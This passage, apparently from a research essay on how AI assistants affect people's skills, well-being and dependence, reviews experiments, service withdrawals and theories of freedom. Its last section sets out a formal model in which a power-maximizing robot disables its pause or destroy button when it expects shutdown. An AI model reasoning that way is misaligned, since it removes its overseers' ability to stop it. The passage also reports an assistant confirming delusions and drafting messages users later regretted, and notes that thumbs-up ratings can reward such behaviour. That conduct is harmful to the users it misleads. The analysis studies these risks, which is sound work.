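Lottery winnings and inheritances also belong to the recipient for good, like a key that the assistant hands over. They can therefore be used to test whether people need to earn control, but not how people are affected by control that would vanish if an assistant stopped working. Temporary and long-term cash payments bear on that second question. Even money that people keep can change how much they do for themselves. Donnelly and colleagues cite research showing that people who receive a large inheritance are less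 likely to go on working. In the model, this would be erosion if their skills or contacts faded as a result. But it could also be a sensible use of their freedom, particularly if they disliked their jobs.

### Earning or exercising ability

The evidence that people must earn control to benefit from it is weak. Lottery winners benefited from money they had not earned, cash raised refugees' life satisfaction almost as much as work did, and the difference between people who earned their fortunes and people who inherited them is tiny and inconsistent. The best evidence that earning matters comes from the Rohingya men, who seem to have gained self-worth from a job but not from cash. That may reflect what their community expects of men more than any general human need.

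There is better evidence that people benefit from doing something themselves. The workers gained much more than the cash group, were willing to continue without pay, and had lower well-being on days off. This fits self-determination theory, in which competence comes from acting effectively.

But the job did not demand much ability. Workers walked around and marked a sheet, and after two weeks of practice they rarely made mistakes. Hussam and colleagues note that the refugees could have organized something similar for themselves, but hadn't. They may have lacked somebody who wanted the work done. If so, an assistant could do harm even without eroding anyone's skills. A person who knows that the assistant could finish a task in seconds may find it harder to believe that anybody needs them to do it.

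To separate earning from doing, the experiment would have needed another group of refugees who did the same work but received the 450 taka as a gift, whether or not they completed it. If their well-being had improved as much as the paid workers' did, earning would have added nothing. An equivalent study of an AI assistant would give people the same control over an outcome, have some use their own skills and others make requests, and measure their well-being over several months. None of these studies did that.

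The refugees' jobs also complicate the distinction between self-won and granted control. An outside organization created the jobs, which were assigned at random and ended after eight weeks. The workers had not earned them, just as the monkeys had not earned their levers. Even so, the jobs did the workers good, and six weeks after the jobs ended, they still reported better well-being, less stress and a greater sense of control than the control group. The organization gave them an opportunity to act, but they had to do the work themselves. An assistant could do something similar by finding a person a problem worth solving and leaving them to solve it. That might raise their measured empowerment less than solving the problem for them would, but improve their well-being more.

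## What AI help does to skill and persistence

The refugees had to do their work themselves, but an assistant usually does some of its users' work for them. If users' skills fade as a result, they lose self-won control while gaining the AI-granted kind. Researchers have begun to test this by giving people an AI system, taking it away and seeing how they manage without it.

### When the assistant disappears

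Grace Liu and colleagues recruited 1,222 Americans for the three experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They randomly assigned each person to work through a set of practice problems alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so a person could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems to solve alone. Pay did not depend on the score and there was no penalty for wrong answers, so people who pressed the skip button had chosen not to try.

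The table covers the 1,058 people who passed the researchers' checks.

| Experiment | People | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably overstates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but people with the assistant could reach three by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people working alone (26%) and only 6 of the 191 with AI (3%). The AI group therefore kept perhaps 44 people who would have been excluded if they had worked alone. If none of those 44 could solve any of the final problems, the rest of the AI group would have averaged about 75%,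 and the gap between the groups would disappear.

In the second experiment, everyone tried three easy problems before anyone had access to the AI, and the researchers used their results to decide whom to exclude. People working alone also had a sidebar of solutions they had already seen, and they lost it when the other group lost the assistant. The gap in solving fell from 17 percentage points to 6, which is still unlikely to be chance (p = 0.019). The gap in skipping was 3 points and could easily be chance (p = 0.24).

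The third experiment used practice reading questions for the SAT, an American college admissions test. Both gaps were statistically significant and remained so after the researchers dropped the two lowest scorers from the AI group to make the groups equal in size.

Skipped problems counted as wrong. In each experiment, the gap in skipping was about half the gap in solving, so giving up can explain at most about half of the shortfall. The rest came from people who tried and got the answer wrong.

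Some of the people who lost the assistant may have lacked practice. One of the three final fraction problems repeated a practice problem that people without AI had already attempted by themselves. Losing the assistant may also have been discouraging. Removing the sidebar doesn't fully control for this, because losing three worked examples is a much smaller loss than losing an assistant that answers every question. Telling one group in advance when they would lose the assistant could help separate frustration from lack of ability.

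Liu and colleagues suggest two other reasons why people might give up, though they tested neither directly. People used to getting answers in seconds may find ordinary effort slow and so ask for help more often, which makes effort feel slower still. They may also never find out what they can do alone, unlike the animals that ended each shock by their own effort.

### Answers and hints

People in the second experiment used the assistant in different ways, and afterwards the researchers asked them how.

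| Main use of the assistant | People | Solved | Skipped | Change in solving since the first three problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting answers | 189 | 65% | 13% | −11 points |
| Getting hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% | +5 points |
| None | 37 | 89% | 7% | +11 points |
| No access to AI | 277 | 77% | 7% | +1 point |

People chose how to use the assistant, so the table doesn't establish that answers do harm and hints don't, even though all four groups did about equally well before the AI arrived. People who had the assistant but didn't use it solved 89% of the final problems, while people who had no access to it solved 77%, though both groups practised without AI. The assistant can hardly have caused this difference. People who turn down help are probably more able or more determined in ways that three easy problems don't reveal, and the same may be true of people who ask only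 for hints.

The final problems were also harder overall than the first three, so the decline among people who asked for answers doesn't necessarily mean they lost any skill. They may have missed the practice that allowed the others to keep up.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, avoided this problem by assigning the kind of help people got. Nearly 1,000 pupils at a large high school in Turkey took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). Some practised with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version designed to protect learning, and some without AI. The protective version gave hints but not answers (KQED, *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*).

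Pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than pupils without AI, but 17% lower on a later test that everyone took alone. Pupils with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher in practice and about the same on the test. This is much better evidence that the form of help matters, because pupils did not choose which kind they got. It also suggests that hints have limits, since they largely prevented the harm but did not help pupils learn more than those without AI.

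Pupils who had used AI, even high achievers, overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles alone, then with simulated AI help on request, then alone again. People asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was removed. People may therefore overuse free, instant help the most, although here too those who asked may have been weaker at the puzzles to begin with.

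Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, watched screen recordings of software developers to see how people use an assistant. Their 52 participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks that used Trio, a Python library new to all of them. Half had a chatbot, based on GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution. On a 27-point quiz taken afterward without AI, the chatbot group scored 4.15 points lower. They were also not significantly faster at the tasks on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions.

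Four people who had the chatbot write all the code finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39% on the quiz. Another four kept asking it to find or check for errors. They took 31 minutes and scored 24%, so relying on AI did not save them time. The seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two people who had the chatbot write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result had the best average score, 86%. Getting the answer may do little harm if the person then studies it. But these groups are tiny, and their members chose for themselves how to use the chatbot.

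### Skills people never gain

The developers were new to Trio, and they learned less about it with the chatbot than they would have without it. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, probably because people without the chatbot ran into more errors and had to fix them. Someone whose skill doesn't grow because they use an assistant ends up less skilled than they would have been, as does someone whose skill shrinks. But the first person never had the control they are missing, so they may not realize that they have missed anything.

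Most experiments on AI and skill measure this kind of loss. Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, gave 120 business students in Brazil two weeks to prepare a ten-minute presentation on a topic in AI. Half could use ChatGPT, and the other half were told to avoid AI assistants. In a surprise test 45 days later, the 43 students who returned from the ChatGPT group averaged 5.75 out of 10, while the 42 from the other group averaged 6.85.

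The ChatGPT users studied for 3.2 hours on average and the others for 5.8. Adjusting for study time reduces the gap from 1.1 points to 0.65, so about 40% of the gap may come from studying less. Whether this left the ChatGPT users worse off overall depends on what they did with the other 2.6 hours and whether they would ever need the material.

Barcaui concludes that the ChatGPT users forgot more quickly. But nobody tested the students right after their presentations, so the ChatGPT users may have known less from the start. Nobody checked whether the other group avoided AI either, although unauthorized use is a serious risk in such studies. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the group without AI used it anyway. If some of Barcaui's students did the same, the true effect of using ChatGPT is probably larger than the measured one.

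AI help can also leave people's own skills roughly unchanged. Shen and Tamkin describe a study by Wu and colleagues (2025) in which AI improved people's work on tasks such as writing a performance review or a welcoming email, but the improvement did not carry over to later tasks they did alone. Wiles and colleagues found the same pattern among consultants without technical training, who could do data science with AI but not without it. The researchers compared the AI to an exoskeleton. In both studies, people gained control only while the help lasted, but the results do not show that they ended up less capable than before.

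### Doctors who already had the skill

To learn whether AI weakens an established skill, researchers have to study people who already have that skill. Colonoscopy is a good case because doctors now examine the bowel both with and without software that points out possible growths.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before centres in Poland introduced AI with 648 from the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors performed all of them without AI. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

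If the software caused this, doctors were missing growths they would previously have found. But the study was not a randomized trial, and the season or the mix of patients may have changed. For example, if doctors tended to use the software on the patients most likely to have adenomas, the patients they examined without it would have had fewer adenomas.

A newer study in Norway found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

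| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the software. Their detection rate looks higher after the software than before it, partly because three doctors with below-average rates did few colonoscopies in the last phase. The researchers detected no change once they adjusted for differences between individual doctors. These doctors seem to have neither gained nor lost skill from using the software, though without a comparison group nobody knows how much they would have improved through ordinary practice. The experienced doctors got no detectable benefit from the software, so they may not have relied on it enough for their skills to suffer.

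The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because their margins of error overlap. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the margin runs from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. For the Polish doctors, it runs from a 47% to an 11% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma. A fall of between 11% and 24% would fit both, although the studies counted slightly different growths.

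Some doctors may even learn better with AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) looked back at the independent work of six doctors and reported that training with the software improved their later colonoscopies. With so few doctors, differences in talent could also explain the result.

### Everyday conversations with Claude

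People also ask assistants for help with matters that have no correct answer, such as what to say to a partner. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.

The researchers consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions conflict with their values. Someone's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could have one of these effects. An AI model rated each relevant conversation from none to severe on a four-level scale. Confirming someone's delusion about a government plot, for example, is severe reality distortion.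 Action distortion covers people who hand over decisions and actions that depend on their values, such as by sending romantic messages exactly as Claude wrote them.

Sharma and colleagues look at what happens to people. This is different from skill, which is what people could do alone, and from empowerment in bits. Someone who asks Claude for a break-up message and sends it has complete control over whether it goes out, but the message may not express what they feel.

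Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, though that would still be 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

The researchers also found signs that the harm had actually happened, in 0.048% of conversations for false beliefs and 0.018% for actions. Some people had sent messages drafted by Claude and then wrote that "it wasn't me". The percentages are probably too low, because somebody who regrets a message may never tell Claude. The model's ratings are also rough. They were within one level of human raters' more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

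In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were far below average when people had acted against their values, which they often said they regretted, but above average when people had come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

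Developers who train assistants on such ratings could therefore reward the behaviour they want to avoid. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores an assistant's responses during training, on 360 artificial prompts. Its scores neither strongly encouraged disempowering responses nor reliably discouraged them. Ratings may also fail to reveal lost skill. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people with the chatbot found the tasks easier and enjoyed them, but learned less.

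### Minutes, weeks and years

Few of these studies lasted long enough to show what happens to someone who uses an assistant every day.

| Study | Time with AI | Test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Part of a session of about 15 minutes | Immediately |
| Shen and Tamkin | Up to 35 minutes | Immediately |
| Bastani and colleagues | Four 90-minute sessions | After access ended |
| Barcaui | Two weeks | 45 days later |
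| Budzyń and colleagues | Up to three months | During the same three months |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 69 to 312 colonoscopies per doctor | In later colonoscopies |

A drop in performance right after AI help may disappear after an hour of working alone, or it may grow with every month of use. The experiments on fractions and reading don't show which happens. Barcaui's results suggest that some differences in knowledge last for weeks, but the students studied with ChatGPT for only one period.

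*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) has the longest record, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for practising competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. Among users with no link to the elite contests, skill grew more slowly in those whose practice records more strongly showed the pattern the study tracks. This was not true of users on the contests' rosters. The paper attributes the difference to strong programmers using AI to add to their practice while others use it to replace practice. But people reach elite contests because they are already good at learning, so the same habits might not work for everyone else.

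*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) attributes the gap in the evidence partly to the limits of measurement. Experiments can measure what people learn, but only on a small scale. AI companies have records of how enormous numbers of people use AI, but these don't show what those people could do without it. The paper accepts that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

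### When losing a skill does little harm

People have always given up skills when better tools arrived. Sharma and colleagues do not consider someone disempowered if they have GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars. The person has swapped a difficult skill for a tool that works better, and can spend the time saved on something else.

Liu and colleagues argue that the results on fractions matter even though a calculator can do fractions, because people need to understand them before they can learn algebra. An adult who will never study algebra can safely forget how to divide fractions, but a child who never learns may be unable to learn other things later. Loss of skill is therefore more serious for beginners, who are also the people most likely to need help.

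Some skills matter because people use them to check an AI's work. Shen and Tamkin tested debugging and code reading because developers need both to catch an AI's mistakes. A developer who relies on AI and loses these skills can't easily tell when to stop relying on it.

For other skills, whether a tool helps overall depends largely on how often it is available. Suppose colonoscopy software raises detection by 3 percentage points when it is on (a figure invented for illustration) and lowers it by 6 points when it is off, the fall seen in Poland. If doctors use it for 95% of procedures, detection rises by 2.55 points on average. If they use it for half, detection falls by 1.5 points. The software raises average detection only if doctors use it more than two-thirds of the time, so a hospital might do best to use it for nearly every patient or not at all.

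That calculation covers what a skill produces, which is all that matters to the patient. The person who has the skill may also value using it. GPS gets a sailor home more reliably than the stars do, but a sailor who loved navigating by the stars and forgot how has lost something that GPS does not replace.

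## What happens when supplied control can be withdrawn

People can lose the control an AI assistant gives them if its servers fail, regulators ban it or the company retires the model. Most of the evidence on what happens to people afterwards comes from other kinds of help, beginning with studies in nursing homes in the 1970s.

### A plant to look after

Langer and Rodin, in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), suspected that nursing-home residents were frail partly because they had almost nothing left to decide. At a home in Connecticut, the administrator told the residents of one floor that they were responsible for themselves, and gave them choices to make and a plant each to care for. The administrator told residents of another floor that the staff were responsible for them, and the staff looked after their plants. Residents of both floors had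 plants, much as the Master and Yoked monkeys both had treats, but only those on the first of these floors were given control. They became more alert, took part in more activities and had a greater sense of well-being.

Rodin and Langer returned 18 months later and reported in 1977 that these residents were still happier and more active. They also reported that fewer had died, which made the study famous. Green (2014), a psychologist at York University in Toronto, reports 7 deaths among the 47 residents who looked after their own plants (15%) and 13 among the 44 who did not (30%).

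The journal published a correction a year later. According to Hall's *Hotels and houseplants*, the correction lowered the test statistic, z, from 3.14 to 1.73 and called the difference in deaths "only marginally significant". Green puts the corrected p-value at about 0.08, which means a gap this large would appear about 8 times in 100 if the extra control had made no difference to survival. Hall concludes that there was no true effect on mortality. That goes too far, because a study of 91 people could easily miss a real effect, but the deaths are still weak evidence. Hall also found that hardly anyone who cites the study cites the correction.

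The design is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. Langer and Rodin assigned whole floors, not individuals, to keep neighbours from comparing their treatment. As Hall points out, one floor may have had fitter residents, more sunlight or better staff. In effect the study compares two floors, and no calculation based on 91 separate people allows for that. The World Database of Happiness' entry *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* records only 45 respondents, about half the residents. The psychologist James Coyne, quoted in McKnight's *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month’s LeadingAge conference?*, sees the experiment as typical of the flashy, loosely controlled research of its time, including some of Coyne's own.

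Even if the benefits were real, the experiment shows what happened to people who went on having choices. Nobody took the plants away.

### When the students stopped coming

In another experiment from 1976, the help did end after two months. Richard Schulz arranged for students to visit residents of a private, church-affiliated retirement home. One group of residents decided how often the students came and how long they stayed. A second group had no say but knew when to expect visits, and a third received them without warning. Schulz matched the visits across these three groups so that everyone had about the same amount of company. A fourth group had no visits.

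Schulz's study had only 40 residents, ten in each group (Dickens, Richards and colleagues, 2011, *Interventions targeting social isolation in older people*). After two months, residents who chose or could predict their visits were more socially active, spent more time on active pursuits and had planned more activities. But these differences were significant only when Schulz pooled those two groups and compared them with the other two, also pooled. Residents who controlled the visits did not do detectably better than residents who only knew when the visits would happen.

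This limits what we can conclude about control from the experiment. A resident who learns that a student is coming at three on Tuesday can't change the visit, so they have zero bits of control over it. But they may gain some control over the rest of the day, because they can get dressed, think of a story to tell and bathe at another time. Or they may just enjoy looking forward to the visit. With ten people per group, a study is more likely than not to miss any difference smaller than about 0.9 standard deviations, so control could still have added some benefit. Dickens and colleagues also rated the study at high risk of bias.

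Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed up 24, 30 and 42 months after the visits ended (*Long-Term Effects of Control and Predictability-Enhancing Interventions*, 1978). The two groups that had benefited had declined steeply in health and in what staff called zest for life, while the residents who had received random visits or none had stayed about the same.

Losing company can't fully explain this, since the residents with random visits had lost just as much. Age probably can't either. Residents who controlled their visits were the oldest, averaging 85.0, but those who could predict them averaged 79.8, younger than the random-visit group at 83.4. Both declining groups had been able to plan around their visits. Still, in groups of ten, a few illnesses could produce this pattern, and some of the decline may just have been the end of a temporary lift.

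Attachment may have added to the loss. In *Resident and Family Carer Perspectives*, a recent study of student placements in Australian aged-care homes, residents said being challenged by the students motivated them and made them feel accomplished. They also became fond of the students and missed them after the placements ended.

Schulz and Hanusa offered an explanation for why their residents declined while Langer and Rodin's did well. The administrator in Connecticut had told residents that they were capable of running their own lives, a belief they could apply to everything else they did. Schulz's residents could only credit a student who would leave after two months. The contrast fits the worry about AI assistants, but it may fit too neatly, because it compares two small experiments in different homes with different measures.

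Control that comes and goes may also be harmful in itself. *The Relevance of Control Beliefs for Health and Aging* (Lachman, Neupert and Agrigoroaei, 2011) describes a study by Eizenman and colleagues that asked older adults about their sense of control every week for seven months. People whose answers fluctuated more were more likely to have died five years later, and the fluctuations predicted death better than the average level of perceived control did. An unreliable assistant might cause such fluctuations, but so might failing health, which is the more obvious explanation for the deaths. The study also measured how much control people believed they had, not how much they actually had.

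People can adapt to losing control. Lachman and colleagues report that older adults often protect their overall sense of control by caring less about goals they can no longer reach. Someone who loses an assistant that helped them compose music might take up gardening and feel just as much in charge of their life, even though their measured empowerment would be lower. The end of an opportunity also doesn't always bring a collapse. The Rohingya refugees whose jobs ended after eight weeks were still better off than the control group six weeks later, but they had known from the start when the work would stop.

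### Two years of payments or twelve

Knowing when help will end can change what people do with it while it lasts. The best test of this is a basic income trial in rural Kenya, described in *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye et al., 2023). The charity GiveDirectly provided the money, and the types of payment were assigned at random across 295 villages.

| Villages | What each adult received |
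|---|---|
| 44 | About $0.75 a day for 12 years |
| 80 | About $0.75 a day for 2 years |
| 71 | About $500 at the start |
| 100 | Nothing |

For the first two years, the first two groups got the same payments at the same times and differed only in what they expected afterward. The lump sum was about equal to the two years of payments combined.

After about two years, all three kinds of payment had done some good. People did not work less overall, though many moved from paid jobs into running their own businesses. The lump sum and the 12-year payments helped businesses considerably more than the two-year payments. Many people who expected 12 years of income joined savings clubs, in which members pay into a pot and take turns receiving all of it. Each payout was large enough to open a shop or buy stock.

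So the same monthly income gave people more room to act when they could count on it. A measure of what someone could buy this month would have scored the first two groups equally, while one that covered a long enough period would have shown the difference. But the result doesn't isolate the effect of security, because twelve years of payments are also worth about six times as much as two, and people who expect to be richer can take more risks whether or not they worry about losing the money.

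Once the lump sum has arrived, the donor can't easily take it back, and people used it to start businesses that could go on earning. But it did less for recipients' mental health than the monthly payments did, possibly because running a new business is stressful. Even when nobody can withdraw control, people can lose it through their own mistakes, whereas someone who spends a monthly payment badly gets another the next month.

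Researchers telephoned the villages in 2020, during the pandemic and soon after the two-year payments stopped. Recipients of all three kinds of payment were still less likely to have gone hungry than people in villages without payments, although the income from their new businesses had mostly disappeared. There was no sign of the steep decline that Schulz and Hanusa saw. Cash may have more lasting benefits than company because a household can spend it on goats, a roof or school fees.

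None of these villagers lived with a donor who might change its mind at any moment, so the trial doesn't test revocability.

### Losing an AI service

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT there and restored it about four weeks later. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the ban to find out how much programmers had come to rely on the chatbot.

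Their first analysis, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Compared with other European countries, output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Interest in tools for getting round the ban rose at the same time. This suggests that some people lost their control only until they found another way in.

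The second analysis, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), used data on more than 36,000 users and reached a different result. After the ban, experienced programmers in Italy became less productive at routine tasks, while less experienced ones produced more and better code than they had with ChatGPT. The less experienced programmers may have been using it badly, spending their time writing prompts and fixing its mistakes. If so, the ban took away a tool that had only seemed to give them more control.

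Both analyses concern a chatbot that had existed for four months, so hardly anyone had forgotten how to work without it. Losing an assistant after five years of daily use could have quite different effects. Evidence from outages is limited in the same way, since most last only hours. Cheng, Lin and Zhao found in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* (2024) that share trading fell while ChatGPT was down. This suggests that investors were using it, but they lose little by buying shares a few hours later.

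Losses that companies choose to impose provoke a stronger reaction. In February 2023, the company behind Replika, an AI companion, removed its erotic role play. De Freitas and colleagues found that many users felt the companion they knew had gone, and mourned it. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. After an outcry, it brought the model back for paying users within days, then removed it again in February 2026. Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. Some people had built their work around the model and others had grown attached to it. Lai concluded that individual complaints became a protest about rights because OpenAI had given users no choice.

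That finding is the closest thing to evidence that people mind being at a supplier's discretion, as well as the loss itself. But it comes from people who were upset enough to post, and angry posts are a poor measure of well-being. Nobody seems to have measured regular users' well-being before and after they lost an assistant and compared them with people who kept theirs. Until someone does, the nursing-home studies, now nearly fifty years old, are among the few guides to how people fare after losing supplied control.

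### What Bandura called proxy agency

In *Social Cognitive Theory* (2001), the psychologist Albert Bandura distinguishes acting for oneself, acting together with others, and proxy agency, in which people get someone with more resources, expertise or influence to act for them. Children do this through their parents and citizens through their representatives. People also do it when they could manage alone, because somebody else would do the job better or because they don't want the work and worry of direct control.

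Bandura saw relying on a proxy as a normal and useful part of life. Nobody has time to master everything, and insisting on treating one's own illnesses would not be an admirable form of independence. But people who rely on a proxy don't develop the skill themselves, and their security depends on the proxy's competence, power and favour.

These three conditions can fail separately. An assistant that breaks down or gives bad advice lacks competence. During Italy's ban, OpenAI was willing and technically able to serve Italians but no longer had the legal power to do so. The users who lost GPT-4o had lost the company's favour, in that OpenAI could have kept the model running but decided not to. Only the third case involves control that the supplier could withdraw at its own discretion. In all three cases, someone who still had the skill could fall back on it.

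Bandura's account helps explain why a person might choose to depend on a proxy and not regret it. It doesn't settle whether the insecurity of that dependence harms them at all while the proxy is competent, powerful and kind.

### A door that someone could close

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has the power to interfere in a person's choices at will. The standard example is a slave whose kindly master never gives an order, so the slave always does as they please. Pettit thinks it is absurd to call this slave free just because nobody interferes, since everything the slave does is done with the master's permission.

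Pettit's later paper, *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011), extends an argument of Isaiah Berlin's. Berlin compared a person's freedom to the number of doors open to them, including doors they don't want to go through, because otherwise a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. Pettit agrees, and adds the case of a prisoner who flatters the warden into unlocking the cell. He argues that if people can't make themselves free by adjusting their wishes, they can't do it by winning over whoever holds the keys. He concludes that freedom requires both open doors and the absence of a doorkeeper who could close them at will.

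Suppose an assistant will open any of eight doors on request, and the person could open only two of them alone. On this view, the assistant gives the person 3 bits of control. But if the company behind it can end the service as it pleases, the person has no freedom with respect to the other six doors, even if the company never ends it.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that freedom depends on how probable interference is. Both measure a person's freedom by the combinations of things they could do, weighted by the chance that nobody would stop them. They argue that a slave with a kindly master usually has little freedom by that measure, because many combinations are unavailable. For example, the slave can speak their mind or keep the master's goodwill, but not both. Kramer also imagines a giant who is strong enough to rule everyone in the area but has no wish to, and goes off to live alone.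 Pettit's theory seems to imply that the giant makes the neighbours unfree merely by existing. Kramer finds this as absurd as Pettit finds the idea that a slave with a kindly master is free.

We can express much of this reply in terms of empowerment. Suppose the person in the hallway can enter any of eight rooms and can also choose whether to criticize the company that runs the assistant. With their own keys, they have 8 × 2 = 16 possible outcomes, or 4 bits. Now suppose they rely on the assistant instead, and the company cuts off its critics, leaving them with only the two unlocked rooms. The person can keep quiet and have eight rooms or criticize and have two, for a total of 10 outcomes, or 3.32 bits. The threat reduces their empowerment by 0.68 bits even if they never criticize the company and it never cuts anyone off. Counting only rooms would miss this loss, because the person can still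 reach all eight by keeping quiet.

The ordinary risk of withdrawal is also simple to include. If the service has a 5% chance each year of ending for good, the chance that it is still running after ten years is 0.95^10, or about 60%. A person who has 3 bits while it runs and 1 bit without it would then have 2.2 bits on average. Heitzig and Potham's metric, which counts the goals a person can attain, would also reflect this risk, but only if the robot's model of the world included it.

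So Carter and Kramer are right that an accurate measure already accounts for most of what is bad about revocability. But accuracy would be hard to achieve, because the developers of an empowering assistant would have to estimate how likely their own company was to withdraw it, and in response to what. They have poor information about the likelihood and some incentive to be optimistic about both.

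Pettit's remaining case is a slave whose master would never interfere, whatever the slave did. The measure shows no loss here, but Pettit still sees one. It would have to be a loss of standing, because the slave is still someone who needs permission. Many people do care about this, and the reaction to OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o suggests that some care about it with software. But no experiment has separated this concern from the fear of losing the help, and it is hard to see how one could, because people who know that someone else can withdraw their control can rarely be certain that it won't happen. In practice, that risk alone is reason enough to value revocable control less than control people keep. Whether to value it even less because of standing depends on whether standing is part of flourishing, and Pettit's critics can reasonably say that it isn't.

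### Roads, banks and courts

All control rests on other people to some extent. Someone who walks to work relies on whoever maintains the pavement. A person's savings are an entry in a bank's records, and their ownership of a house depends on courts that would evict a squatter. Even a skilled surgeon can't operate without a hospital. If control that depends on others doesn't count, hardly anyone has any. If it does count, there seems to be no reason to single out AI assistants.

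Pettit answers that power over others doesn't dominate them when they can effectively check it. A bank can freeze an account, but it needs grounds, the customer can complain or sue, and in many countries insurance covers the deposit if the bank fails. A council can close a road but usually has to give notice, and residents can vote it out. Critics such as Thomas Simpson reply that the voters could turn on a minority, so no arrangement completely removes the possibility of domination. This is a good objection to non-domination as an all-or-nothing ideal, but a much weaker one against the claim that some suppliers are more constrained than others.

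Having a second supplier also lowers the risk of losing access. If two companies offer equally good assistants, and each has an independent 5% chance of ending its service in a given year, the chance of losing both that year is 0.25%. The person may depend on assistants as much as before, but much less on either company. The second supplier protects them less if both services run in the same data centre or fall under the same ban, or if only one holds ten years of the person's notes and habits. A model that runs on the person's own computer is harder to withdraw, but it can still break down, and it does nothing to maintain their skills.

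So the comparison with roads and banks is a reason to examine the terms on which an assistant supplies control, but not a general reason to ignore dependence. Societies built courts, deposit insurance and rights of way over a long time, largely because people had suffered without them. Most users of AI assistants, by contrast, have a contract that the company wrote and can change.

### A robot with a reason to stay switched on

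A company, a regulator or the person using an assistant may withdraw it. Heitzig and Potham ask whether a robot that maximizes human power would let a person switch it off. Their Proposition 10 concerns one person, one robot and two buttons. One button pauses and restarts the robot, and the other destroys it. The robot decides which buttons work.

The person has y bits of power while the robot is active and helping, and a smaller amount, x, when it isn't. A working pause button adds 1 bit, because the person can also decide whether the robot runs. A working destroy button adds another bit. At each step, the robot assigns probability p to being paused and, if the person is able to destroy it, probability q to being destroyed, without modelling the person's reasons for either.

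If the robot disables both buttons, the person has y bits for good. If it leaves the pause button working, they have y + 1 while it is active and x + 1 while it is paused. With γ for how much the robot values each step compared with the one before, the long-run average is roughly

y + 1 − pγ(y − x)

This is more than y only if pγ(y − x) < 1. The robot weighs one extra bit of choice against the help the person would lose during pauses. In Heitzig and Potham's example, x is 90, y is 100 and γ is 0.99. In their simulation, the robot leaves the pause button on if p is below about 1 in 11. If it expected the person to pause it more often than that, it would disable the button.

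The robot is much less willing to be destroyed, because the person would then have only x bits permanently. In the same example, with p at 0.05, the robot disables the destroy button under the paper's rough formula unless q is below about 1 in 1,000. Even a robot that gave almost no help would disable the button if q were above about 1 in 100, because destroying the robot also ends the person's choice of whether to pause it.

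The proof probably understates how strongly dependence affects the pause button. It sets the penalty for having y bits of power as y raised to a negative power, such as 1/y, so a fall from 100 bits to 90 looks minor. But the objective that the paper defines uses a much steeper penalty. With the same settings as in the earlier example of the robot doorman, it is 2^(−y), and the robot leaves the pause button on only if

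pγ(2^(y−x) − 1) < 1

The table compares the two conditions for γ = 0.99. For each, it shows the highest per-step chance of being paused at which the robot would still leave the button working.

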